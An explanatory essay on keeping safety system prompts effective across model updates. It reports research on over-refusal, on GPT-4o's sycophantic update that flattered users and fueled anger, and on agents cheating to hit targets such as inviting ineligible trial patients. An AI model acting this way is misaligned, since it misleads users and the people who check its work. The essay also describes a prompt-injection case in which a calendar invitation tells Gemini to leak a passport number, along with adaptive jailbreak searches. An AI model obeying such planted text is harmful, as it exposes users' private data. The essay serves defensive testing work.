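The fall from 92% to 1% shows that clear instructions for handling a problem can work very well. It doesn't prove that models are fragile to wording, although Zhong and colleagues call them "surprisingly sensitive to prompt details", because the strictest prompt isn't a paraphrase of the loosest. The loosest requires all tests to pass, while the strictest includes an instruction to stop and report the problem. A conscientious programmer would also behave differently under the two.

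A true paraphrase asks for the same behaviour in every case, so if the results change, the model has misinterpreted at least one wording. Few of the comparisons that people cite on prompt wording use true paraphrases. Karvonen and Marks's four instructions share an aim but give different advice. The two-sentence version of the Llama 2 prompt omits most of the original's content. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three wordings of each of their prompts, but their averages for each family and level of clarity pool the three, so those averages don't show the effect of wording.

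Tests that paraphrase only the safety prompt are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Breaking the Benchmark*, in which Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from a bias test whose correct answer is always that the text doesn't say. They changed the grammar and vocabulary, and one of them checked that the meaning stayed the same. They also generated new scenarios. With the rewritten material, models were more likely to guess an answer based on a stereotype. Only the reworded questions are strict paraphrases, since the new scenarios could involve different groups of people.

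Developers can run the missing test themselves. They would write several versions of a safety prompt, have people confirm that each asks for the same thing, and run all of them on the same model and attacks. Some of the variation in ASR will be chance. A rough estimate of the part that comes from wording is:

$$\sigma_{\text{wording}} \approx \sqrt{\,s^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}\,}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the ASRs across the versions, p̄ is their average and n is the number of attacks. If ten versions average 10% on 200 attacks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, chance alone would produce about 2.1 points and wording would contribute about 4.5. Two versions with the same meaning would then typically differ by several points, and a developer who had tested only one couldn't tell whether its ASR was unusually low. The formula probably underestimates the effect of wording,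 because testing every version on the same attacks removes some of the chance variation that the formula subtracts. Running the same versions on harmless requests would show whether wording also affects over-refusal.

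## Optimizing prompts for conditions that will change

A developer who knows that the inputs, the wording or the model will change can account for the change while optimizing the prompt, or optimize it again afterwards. Researchers have tried both, but mostly on tasks such as classifying product reviews or reading medical notes. Very few measured refusals.

### Learning from new inputs without labels

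The poor result on DROP, where a prompt tuned on numerical questions failed on questions with phrase answers, came from a 2023 study by Li and colleagues. They tuned prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task, using 16 datasets across six tasks. Their optimizer, APE, uses a language model to generate instructions that would produce a set of worked examples, then keeps the instruction that scores best.

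Changing the dataset hardly mattered on three of the tasks but caused some large losses on the other three. Prompts tuned on reviews from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, classified 69.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 79.7% for prompts tuned on Yelp. The Flipkart prompts' scores on Yelp also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points over five runs, compared with 0.7 for the Yelp prompts, so how well a prompt carried over could differ greatly between runs of the same optimizer.

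Prompts tuned on one task sometimes did better on a second task than prompts tuned on that second task. Prompts tuned on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, scored 79.9% on the social questions in SocialIQA, where SocialIQA's own prompts scored 75.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that variety helped, since OpenbookQA had the most varied vocabulary of the three question sets they compared. Three sets are too few to confirm this, but a developer could easily try prompts tuned on a more varied set.

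Their remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), uses new inputs that nobody has labelled yet, such as last week's user queries. It first runs the prompt generator on different parts of the old, labelled data to get K prompts. Each prompt then labels every new input, and the most common label wins:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[M(p_k, x) = y\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when prompt k gives label y and 0 otherwise. GPO keeps an input only if the winning label's share of the votes is above a threshold. It then mixes the kept examples with an equal amount of the old data and runs APE on the mixture.

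| Old data → new data | Score on old data, APE → GPO | Score on new data, APE → GPO | Prompt tuned on the new data's true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Flipkart | 79.7 → 79.1 | 78.4 → 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA → OpenbookQA | 75.6 → 76.7 | 71.2 → 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP, numbers → phrases | 51.9 → 52.2 | 20.1 → 27.7 | 63.1 |

GPO closed 84% of the gap on OpenbookQA, 31% on Flipkart and 18% on the phrase questions. Scores on the old data fell by at most 0.6 points, or one point when all K prompts voted on each answer.

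Labelling explains less of the improvement than it appears to. When Li and colleagues added the new inputs to APE without labels, the score reached 80.3 on Flipkart and 77.5 on OpenbookQA, which is most of the improvement. Labels mattered on the phrase questions, where adding unlabelled inputs lowered the score to 16.1. But a simple human-written prompt scored 37.1 on those questions, well above GPO.

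The phrase questions also show how voting can fail. Keeping only inputs on which the prompts gave the same answer raised label accuracy from 81.9% to 94.2% on Flipkart, but only from 3.6% to 3.7% on the phrase questions, where the shared answers were nearly all wrong.

That would worry me more for jailbreaks than for reviews, if "me" were a bank with a chatbot.

A new jailbreak works by resembling a request that the model should answer. If the model labels it harmless under all K prompts, the filter keeps it, and the next search favors prompts that make the model comply. Li and colleagues didn't test GPO on refusals, so this is a prediction. GPO also needs some of the new inputs before it can start, so it can't respond to a new attack until the attack has already had victims.

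### Preparing for the worst mix of inputs

Distributionally robust optimization doesn't wait for new inputs. It searches for the prompt whose score holds up best over a whole range of possible mixes. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, applied it to prompts with this objective, written here in the symbols used for ordinary prompt optimization:

$$\max_{p}\; \inf_{Q \,:\, D_f(Q\|P)\,\le\,\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[r(M(p,x),\,y)\big]$$

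P is the mix of inputs in the tuning data and Q is some other mix. The term "inf" picks out the lowest average score that any permitted Q can produce, and the search looks for the prompt that makes this lowest score as high as possible. The permitted mixes form a "ball" around P with radius ε. An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P:

$$D_f(Q\|P) = \sum_i P_i\, f\!\left(\frac{Q_i}{P_i}\right)$$

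P_i and Q_i are the shares of input type i in the two mixes. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the mixes match. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of Q_i ln(Q_i/P_i).

Suppose the tuning data contains 90% plain requests and 10% role-play jailbreaks, and ε is 0.1. A mix with a share q of role-play has a KL divergence from the tuning data of q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9). This reaches 0.1 when q is just under 26%, so the ball includes mixes with up to that share of role-play. The two prompts below are invented.

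| Prompt | Right on plain requests | Right on role-play | Average on the tuning mix | Average on the worst mix in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 94% | 88% |
| B | 92% | 85% | 91% | 90% |

An ordinary search selects prompt A, and the robust search selects prompt B. B scores three points lower than A on the expected mix but two points higher on the worst mix.

The experiments compared DRO-InstructZero with InstructZero, the method it extends. In both methods, a vector steers Vicuna as it writes an instruction, which ChatGPT then carries out. Both use a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which vectors to try next. Over 32 small tasks, such as translating words and finding rhymes, mean accuracy rose from 71.9% with InstructZero to 75.6% with DRO-InstructZero. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on 8 and fell on 6, including an 11-point drop on antonyms.

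The abstract reports a much larger gain on rewriting text in a formal style, from 61.3% to 85–90%. That figure comes from tables with many blank cells, so I would trust the full list of tasks instead, where formality rises from 63% to 68%.

Although the method is built for the worst case, it didn't help most on the tasks where performance was worst. The eight tasks where InstructZero scored below 50% averaged 34.0% with InstructZero and 34.4% with this method. The lowest score on any task was 15% with both. One reason may be that the algorithm shifts weight between whole tasks, two at a time, and never searches for the hardest kinds of input within a task. It is also unclear which ball the method uses, since the method section describes KL divergence and the experimental set-up describes a Wasserstein ball, which measures distance differently.

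All of these results concern task accuracy. None of the 32 tasks tests refusals or attacks.

Even a well-tested ball would leave out two changes that matter for safety. The first is a change of model. Q ranges over inputs while M stays fixed, so the objective gives no protection when M changes. PAT's search over several models at once comes closer to providing that protection, but only for the models it includes.

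The other is an attacker who responds to the prompt. The worst Q does depend on the prompt, but it can only change how often existing kinds of input appear. If a jailbreak was absent from the tuning data, any Q that includes it has infinite KL divergence from that data, so no finite ball contains it. Even known attacks can require a large ball, because an attacker who has found that role-play works will send nothing else. A ball that includes this mix needs a radius of ln 10, or about 2.3. At that size, the objective is the prompt's score on its weakest group, which is 60% for A and 85% for B.

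### Rewarding consistent answers

Rewording is easier to prepare for, because a search can generate the rewordings itself. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, tuned prompts for reading medical records, for example to find which type of multiple sclerosis a doctor's note documents. In each round, a language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the original, and it enters the objective as a penalty:

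$$J(p) = \lambda_{\text{perf}} \cdot \text{accuracy}(p) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{stab}} \cdot \text{flip rate}(p)$$

The two λ weights set the trade-off. Another model call takes the wrong answers and the answers that flipped, and generates new prompts. The search accepts the best new prompt if it improves J.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared a search using equal weights of 0.5 with a search for accuracy alone, on three models and three tasks. Equal weights gave a lower flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Averaged over all nine, the flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, and accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Each test used only 50 examples, so a single answer changes a result by two percentage points, and the search seems to have used the same examples to choose its prompts.

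The most dramatic result, and the most suspicious, came from a yes-or-no task about whether a patient's chart supports an instruction. Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, while its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. With equal weights, J rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so the search did well by its own measure. But a model that always answers "yes" never flips, and it would also score 0.25 if half the right answers were "yes".

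A safety prompt could have the same problem, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent and has an ASR of zero. A stability term for refusals would therefore need to be paired with a penalty for over-refusal. Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't test refusals, but they found that prompts with similar accuracy on the same model and task had very different flip rates, and this probably applies to any prompt. Even if the search doesn't account for flips, measuring them among the finalists takes little effort. Century Health, the company behind the study, now does this before it releases a prompt.

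### Searching again after each change

When a provider retires a model, most developers seem to keep the old prompt and hope it still works rather than adapt it. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 22,555 code changes from public GitHub projects and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About 8% involved changes to prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. An estimated 82% of the switches to a new model came after the old model's shutdown date, when developers could no longer compare the two side by side. Short notice is part of the reason. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and some preview models get only two weeks.

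*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a software company, moves its prompts to a new model. Tursio runs a set of tests on the new model, revises the prompts that fail, and repeats until everything passes, then checks the existing workload. The paper reports that the first attempt took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks.

A new search may not be worth the effort. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering system at Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be retired. They tried several ways of adapting the prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and compared each with the old prompt on that model. MIPROv2 is an optimizer that chooses instructions and worked examples together.

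| Prompt on Nova 2 Lite | "I don't know" answers, company questions | Change in correctness, company questions | Change in correctness, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2.1% | – | – |
| Rewritten by Amazon's tool | 1.1% | +2.5 points | −3.3 points |
| MIPROv2, rewarded for word overlap | 7.5% | +8.0 points | −0.5 points |
| MIPROv2, rewarded by a correctness judge | 6.4% | +6.6 points | −2.2 points |
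| By hand, key instructions in capitals | 7.4% | +2.6 points | +1.7 points |

Only MIPROv2 clearly improved results on the company's questions, partly because the model declined to answer more often. The improvement didn't appear on HotpotQA, a public test, even though the MIPROv2 prompts were tuned on it. Casey and colleagues concluded that the old prompt generalized surprisingly well.

Other tasks give a new search more to gain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure what a developer loses by reusing a prompt:

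$$\Delta(M_s \to M_t) = A(M_t,\, p^{*}_{s}) - A(M_t,\, p^{*}_{t})$$

A is the score, and p*ₛ and p*ₜ are the best prompts found for the source and target models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's best prompt scored 68.70% on Llama-3.1-70B, 10.8 points below the 79.47% of Llama's own best prompt. Llama's best prompt lost only 2.4 points when moved to GPT-5. Chlenski and colleagues also found that the effect of moving a prompt between two models can depend on the direction, so a successful move is weak evidence that the reverse move will work.

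PromptBridge is designed to avoid a full search for every prompt when the model changes. It searches for the best prompts for the old and new models on a few calibration tasks, then uses a strong language model to describe how those prompts differ. Another model call applies that description to prompts for other tasks. With OpenAI's o3 as the new model, the adapted prompts did 27% better than the old ones on SWE-Bench, which tests fixing real software, and 39% better on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. This could save a company with hundreds of prompts a lot of searching, but a company with one safety prompt would probably do better to tune it directly.

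*RLPE* (2026) trains a model to write prompts. This model reads records of another model's attempts at a task, writes one fixed prompt for it, and is rewarded for how well that prompt works. Its prompts also improved models from other families and models six times larger than the one it trained with. The skill of writing prompts transfers to new models, but each one still gets its own prompt.

These are all gains in task performance. AEGIS comes closest to a safety test. There, the prompt from a new search on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite caught far more of the attacks hidden in student work than the prompt from GPT-4.1-mini did, mostly by making the model more likely to flag work as an attack. That is still a large practical improvement, and much larger than any Verint reported.

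### When the search isn't rewarded for safety

A developer who re-tunes a prompt after an update usually wants to recover lost accuracy. If the score doesn't measure safety, the search can delete a safety instruction without penalty. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that updates driven only by errors can quickly overwrite instructions that the old prompt depended on, so its method lowers the error on the new model while keeping the prompt close to the old one. Safety instructions are especially exposed to overwriting because they almost never help on a test set of ordinary requests.

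Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, 2026) measured how much the choice of reward matters. They started with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" on GPT-4.1 and revised it over 50 steps with TextGrad, an optimizer that uses written criticism. After each step, they measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 300 harmful HarmBench requests that the optimizer hadn't used.

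With a reward for helpfulness, the attack success rate (ASR) started at 7% and then stayed at or below 5%. The scorer apparently treated harmful answers as unhelpful, and the optimizer soon added safety instructions without being told to. Nobody had asked for a less safe prompt in any of the runs, but ASR rose from 8% to a peak of 27% with a reward for correctness, and it peaked at 24% with another scorer that separates helpfulness from harm more strictly.

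Taking the highest of 50 measurements exaggerates the rise, but with 300 requests, chance would add only a few points. A bigger caveat is that the search trained on harmful requests. A company's tuning data would be mostly harmless, so the pressure to remove refusals might be weaker. Zhao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, in which ordinary optimizers are aimed at harmful output. The optimizers raised the average danger score of Qwen 3 8B, a small model, from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

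Some searches optimize prompts for both performance and safety, such as SoS, an evolutionary method mentioned by Kolbeinsson and colleagues. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, offers the most explicit protection during a change of model. It divides a prompt into its meaning, its output structure and the formatting that a particular model expects, and the search changes only the last two. The search maximizes task score minus a penalty for risks such as unstable output, and rejects any candidate that breaks a safety policy or produces unreadable output. If the best candidate does worse than the old prompt in validation, the developer keeps the old one.

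On a catalogue of 128,000 labelled product records, the automatic prompts matched those of human experts and cut manual work by 97%. Most runs settled within 8 to 13 trials. The published comparisons cover accuracy and cost but not attacks or over-refusal, so the safety check remains untested. Keeping the meaning of a safety instruction unchanged also does not guarantee the same effect, since the tests of fixed instructions showed that the same words can make one model much more cautious and barely affect another.

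A small check can also miss unsafe answers. Amazon's search tries each candidate on as few as ten examples before the larger validation. If a candidate gave an unsafe answer to one harmful request in twenty, a test with ten harmful requests would miss the problem 60% of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of harmful requests needed to notice a rise in ASR from a to b, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm:

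$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[a(1-a) + b(1-b)\big]}{(b-a)^2}$$

To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 430 requests for each prompt, or somewhat fewer if both prompts are tested on the same ones. The same formula gives the number of harmless requests needed to detect a change in over-refusal. This is far more data than RPO or PAT used for tuning, but the requests don't need new labels after an update, because a harmful request stays harmful when the model changes. The developer does need new attacks, since jailbreaks written against the old prompt and model are weak evidence of what an attacker could do to the new ones.

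## Prompts compared with other safeguards over time

Guardrails might need less re-tuning and re-testing than prompts. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects or blocks inputs, outputs or actions, so it can at least stay the same when the model changes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a guardrail with ordinary safety instructions on six agents.

### Safety instructions against a guardrail

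Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. In one, a customer asks for every order from the past 30 days, and the agent has to look up the customer and today's date before requesting the orders. The tools work normally in 398 scenarios. In the other 182, a tool returns an error, incomplete data, too much data, several matches instead of one, or text that contains an attacker's instructions.

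Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether each run's answer reflects what the tools returned and whether its tool calls match a reference sequence in choice, arguments and order. The score is the percentage of runs that pass both checks. It measures reliability more than safety, because an agent can fail by booking a meeting without checking for clashes, and only one of the five faults is an attack.

The prompt defence adds safety instructions to the system prompt. The guardrail holds each proposed tool call while three separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether the arguments are right, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is pointless. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback and tries again. If a check still fails after two retries, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person.

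| Model | Runs failed with no defence | Gain from instructions | Gain from guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 28% | +0.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | +0.4 points | +5.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 29% | −0.3 points | +2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | +5.5 points | +7.7 points |

A difference of 0.3 points is about two of the 580 scenarios, so the instructions had no detectable effect on the first three models. Naik and colleagues suggest that capable models have already learned such rules. These models still failed more than a quarter of the runs, and the guardrail corrected some of those failures, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result.

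But the failures may have been the wrong kind for a safety instruction to fix. In about half of the strong models' failures, the agent skipped a tool call that the task needed, and a general instruction to be safe doesn't tell an agent to check for clashing meetings. DeepSeek more often picked the wrong tool, and Naik and colleagues think the advice on tool use in the instructions helped with that. They designed the guardrail after seeing where agents failed, so it included a check for skipped tools. A fairer comparison would use a prompt that tells the agent to check the same three things before each call, which they didn't test. The result is therefore weak evidence that prompts are useless on strong models, and it provides very little evidence about attacks.

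An independent test of the guardrail would also be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, marked the runs and ran the guardrail, so the guardrail's judgments about missing tool calls may match the answer key unusually well, although people approved each scenario and agreed with the model's marking in 56 of 60 sample cases. Seven of the eight authors work at Vectara, which sells the same three checks as a product, according to its *Introducing a New Guardian Agent*. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the product that December. Vectara calls such safeguards "guardian agents", and its *Guardian Agents Benchmark*, which describes an earlier version of the benchmark with about 900 scenarios, lists validating them among its purposes.

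On Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrail rescued 30 of 151 failed runs and spoiled 2 of 429 good ones, which Naik and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 0.5%. That rate excludes false flags that the agent got past on a retry, so the guardrail may have flagged many more good calls than it spoiled.

The guardrail carried over between models much better than the instructions did. With DeepSeek as the source model, Claude retains 7% of the gain from the instructions and 74% of the gain from the guardrail.

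### A warning that still worked on the next version

A test with a real attacker shows much more clearly how well prompts work. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team had Gemini summarise a calendar invitation containing the attacker's hidden instructions to copy the user's passport number into the event, where the attacker could read it. TAP, the attack that refines its wording over many attempts, worked on Gemini 2.0 in every test case.

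The team then added a warning at the end of the prompt, after the invitation, telling the model not to expose private information. For the next version, Gemini 2.5, they also trained the model on successful attacks paired with safe responses. These are TAP's success rates when the attacker could adapt to the defence:

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
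| Gemini 2.5, with the extra training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning kept 99% of its gain (88.4/89.2) from one version to the next. Training alone did little against this attack, though it helped in other cases. For example, when the attacker used an email instead of an invitation, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5.

This is one kind of attack in one simple scenario, and Shi and colleagues expect that the warning is too closely fitted to it. The warning could also interfere when a user wants Gemini to send private details to a bank or an airline. Still, the gain is large for a short instruction, and the models were among the best of their time. The warning's position may have mattered, since an explanation of prompt injection with examples, placed before the invitation, helped only slightly. But the wording also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate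 the effect of position.

### Changing a prompt overnight

Another reason to use prompts is that they can be changed quickly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the model over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

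OpenAI meant the prompt change to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurement of how much flattery the change removed. It still withdrew the model, so it evidently didn't think the new prompt was enough.

The old prompt may have been part of the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched with a system message with unintended effects. Willison (2025) published a comparison of leaked prompts from before and after the fix, and the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. OpenAI itself attributes the problem to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Both explanations could be right, since a model that has learned to please users might take an instruction to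 adapt to them too far.

The comparison also shows the value of a readable safeguard. Anyone with the two texts could see which sentences had changed, which isn't possible with a change in a model's weights. A business that rents a model through an API usually can't access the weights, but it can write a prompt or put a guardrail around the model. The prompt is much cheaper to run. The guardrail in GuardianAgentBench, for example, needs three extra model calls each time the agent tries to use its tools.

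OpenAI had missed the flattery because none of its tests before release measured it. Its other evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, so it released the model even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. It then added tests for flattery. OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

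### The trouble with relying on a prompt alone

A safety prompt relies on the model under attack to defend itself. An input that confuses the model about whose instructions to follow can also make it disregard the safety prompt. Adaptive attacks have defeated optimized prompts in this way, even though those prompts looked almost perfect in earlier tests. Some outside controls don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, an agent with no tool for sending email can't leak a passport number by email, however an attacker words the request. Shi and colleagues recommend combining trained models with systems such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part.

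The other weakness is upkeep, which differs between safeguards.

| Safeguard | What a new model changes | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | How the model interprets each sentence | Harmful and harmless requests, with and without the prompt |
| Guardrail that reads text or tool calls | The answers and tool calls it has to judge | Missed attacks, false alarms and how the agent reacts to a block |
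| Guardrail that reads the model's activations | The meaning of the numbers it reads | Everything, after retraining the guardrail |
| Safety training | The training itself | The new model with no other safeguard |

A guardrail that checks only users' messages is the safeguard least affected by a change of model, because it doesn't process the model's output. But it can still fail when the messages change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on public prompts and on 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points, although it sometimes answered a harmful request instead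 of classifying it.

Young suspects that some guardrails were trained on the public prompts. The mix of prompts may also explain part of the drop. All but 10 of the new prompts were harmful, while the public ones included many harmless requests, which a lenient guardrail correctly allows even if it is bad at detecting harm.

Some guardrails, called probes, read the model's activations, which adds little computation because the model produces them anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over all tokens, 100 harmful tokens in a document of 10,000 make up only 1% of the average. The team therefore built a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, which improved results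 on long inputs. Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult, and adaptive attacks succeeded about as often as before. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

A probe is also fitted to one version of one model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings, then added random noise to imitate a model update. The chance that the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so a developer monitoring confidence might not notice the failure.

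Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as turning each embedding by about one degree. But their formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate of a vector of length 1. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the vector by about 31 degrees. The experiment therefore shows less about small updates than it seems to. Their advice to retrain the classifier and test it on labelled examples at every update is still sound, because vector spaces differ between models.

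### Newer models are usually safer

Safety training lasts until the model is updated, and the new version's training is usually better. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found that newer ones broke safety rules less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations. The improvement was consistent for Claude and GPT models and less so for Gemini and Qwen.

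Safety improves much less dependably from one model version to the next than over the long term. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents targets that they could reach only by cheating, such as inviting 50 eligible patients to a trial when only 30 qualified. Misconduct was higher than in the previous version in four model families and lower in five. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4, averaged over only three runs each.

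*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar dip in the security of model-written code. For three Chinese developers, the newest versions wrote more secure code than the oldest, so comparing only those two would miss the decline in between.

Trained-in safety can also weaken without an update. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models gave fewer safe answers as users repeated the same harmful request, without any jailbreak. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that models' own resistance to prompt injection fell as the attacking model became more capable, and they advise against relying on that resistance alone.

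Developers need to test all of these safeguards after an update. Prompts probably need the most attention, because a new model can change their effect on both harmful and harmless requests, but they are also the easiest to fix.

### A routine for re-testing

A developer who relies on a safety prompt could do the following:

1. Use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, instead of a name that always leads to the latest version. Record the full system prompt, the tool descriptions, the reasoning setting and the version of the judge.
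2. Keep a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, in the form in which they would arrive in real use. The harmless set needs ordinary requests as well as ones that only look dangerous. Keep part of each set out of tuning, and replace those items once they have influenced the choice of a prompt.
3. Before looking at any results, set a limit for ASR and another for over-refusal.
4. Run the old model with the prompt, and the new model with and without it, on the same requests and with the same judge.
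5. Search for new attacks on the new model with the prompt in place.
6. If either rate is over its limit, revise the prompt and test again on unseen items. Keep the old model in the meantime if the provider still offers it.

Running the new model without the prompt can change the decision. Suppose the limits are 12% for ASR and 6% for over-refusal. The new model has an ASR of 6% with the prompt but refuses 11% of harmless requests. It fails the over-refusal limit, so a developer might start rewriting the prompt or give up on the model. But if the model run without the prompt has an ASR of 11% and an over-refusal rate of 3%, it already meets both limits.

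Almost any new model looks safe when tested only with old attacks, so new attacks are needed. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. If the team had stopped there, they would have missed the adaptive attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time. In the Gemma study, attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time.

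The limit on over-refusal matters because harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a safeguard can do well in attack tests and still be impractical if it refuses too much ordinary traffic. If a service gets 100,000 requests a day and 100 are attacks, a prompt that lowers ASR by 5 points stops five more attacks a day. If the prompt also raises over-refusal by one point, it turns away 999 more harmless requests. That may be a good trade for a service that handles dangerous chemicals but a very bad one for a recipe assistant.

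### How many requests to test

Suppose the old model has an ASR of 10% and the developer wants to notice a rise to 15%. The sample-size formula for re-tuned prompts, with the same error risks, gives:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 682$$

The developer needs about 680 harmful requests per version. With only 100 per version, the chance of detecting the rise is about 19%.

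Running both versions on the same requests usually reduces the number. What matters then is D, the share of requests on which the attack works on one version but not the other:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, D}{0.05^2}$$

If D is 10%, the developer needs about 310 requests. If the results on the two versions were unrelated, D would be 22% and the developer would need about 690, so pairing would save nothing. The developer can estimate D from a small trial before deciding how many requests to collect.

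To analyse the paired results, the developer can use McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guardrails. The test uses only the requests on which the two versions give different results. If only the new version fails on u requests and only the old version fails on v, the statistic is (u − v)²/(u + v), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For example, if 23 of 310 attacks work only on the new version and 8 work only on the old one, the value is 15²/31, or about 7.3, which is good evidence that the new version is less safe.

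The developer should compare the limit with the top of the confidence interval, because a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the new version is safe. A measured ASR of 10% on 680 requests has a margin of about 2.3 points either way, so the top of the interval is about 12.3%. That would pass a limit of 15% but not one of 12%.

Running 68 requests ten times each shows how much the answers vary, but the sample size in the formula is still 68. Li and colleagues correctly accounted for this when they tested Claude Opus 4.7, which did nothing wrong in 80 runs. Each of their 40 scenarios appeared twice with different wording, so they counted 40 cases rather than 80. Even with no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval was 8.8%.
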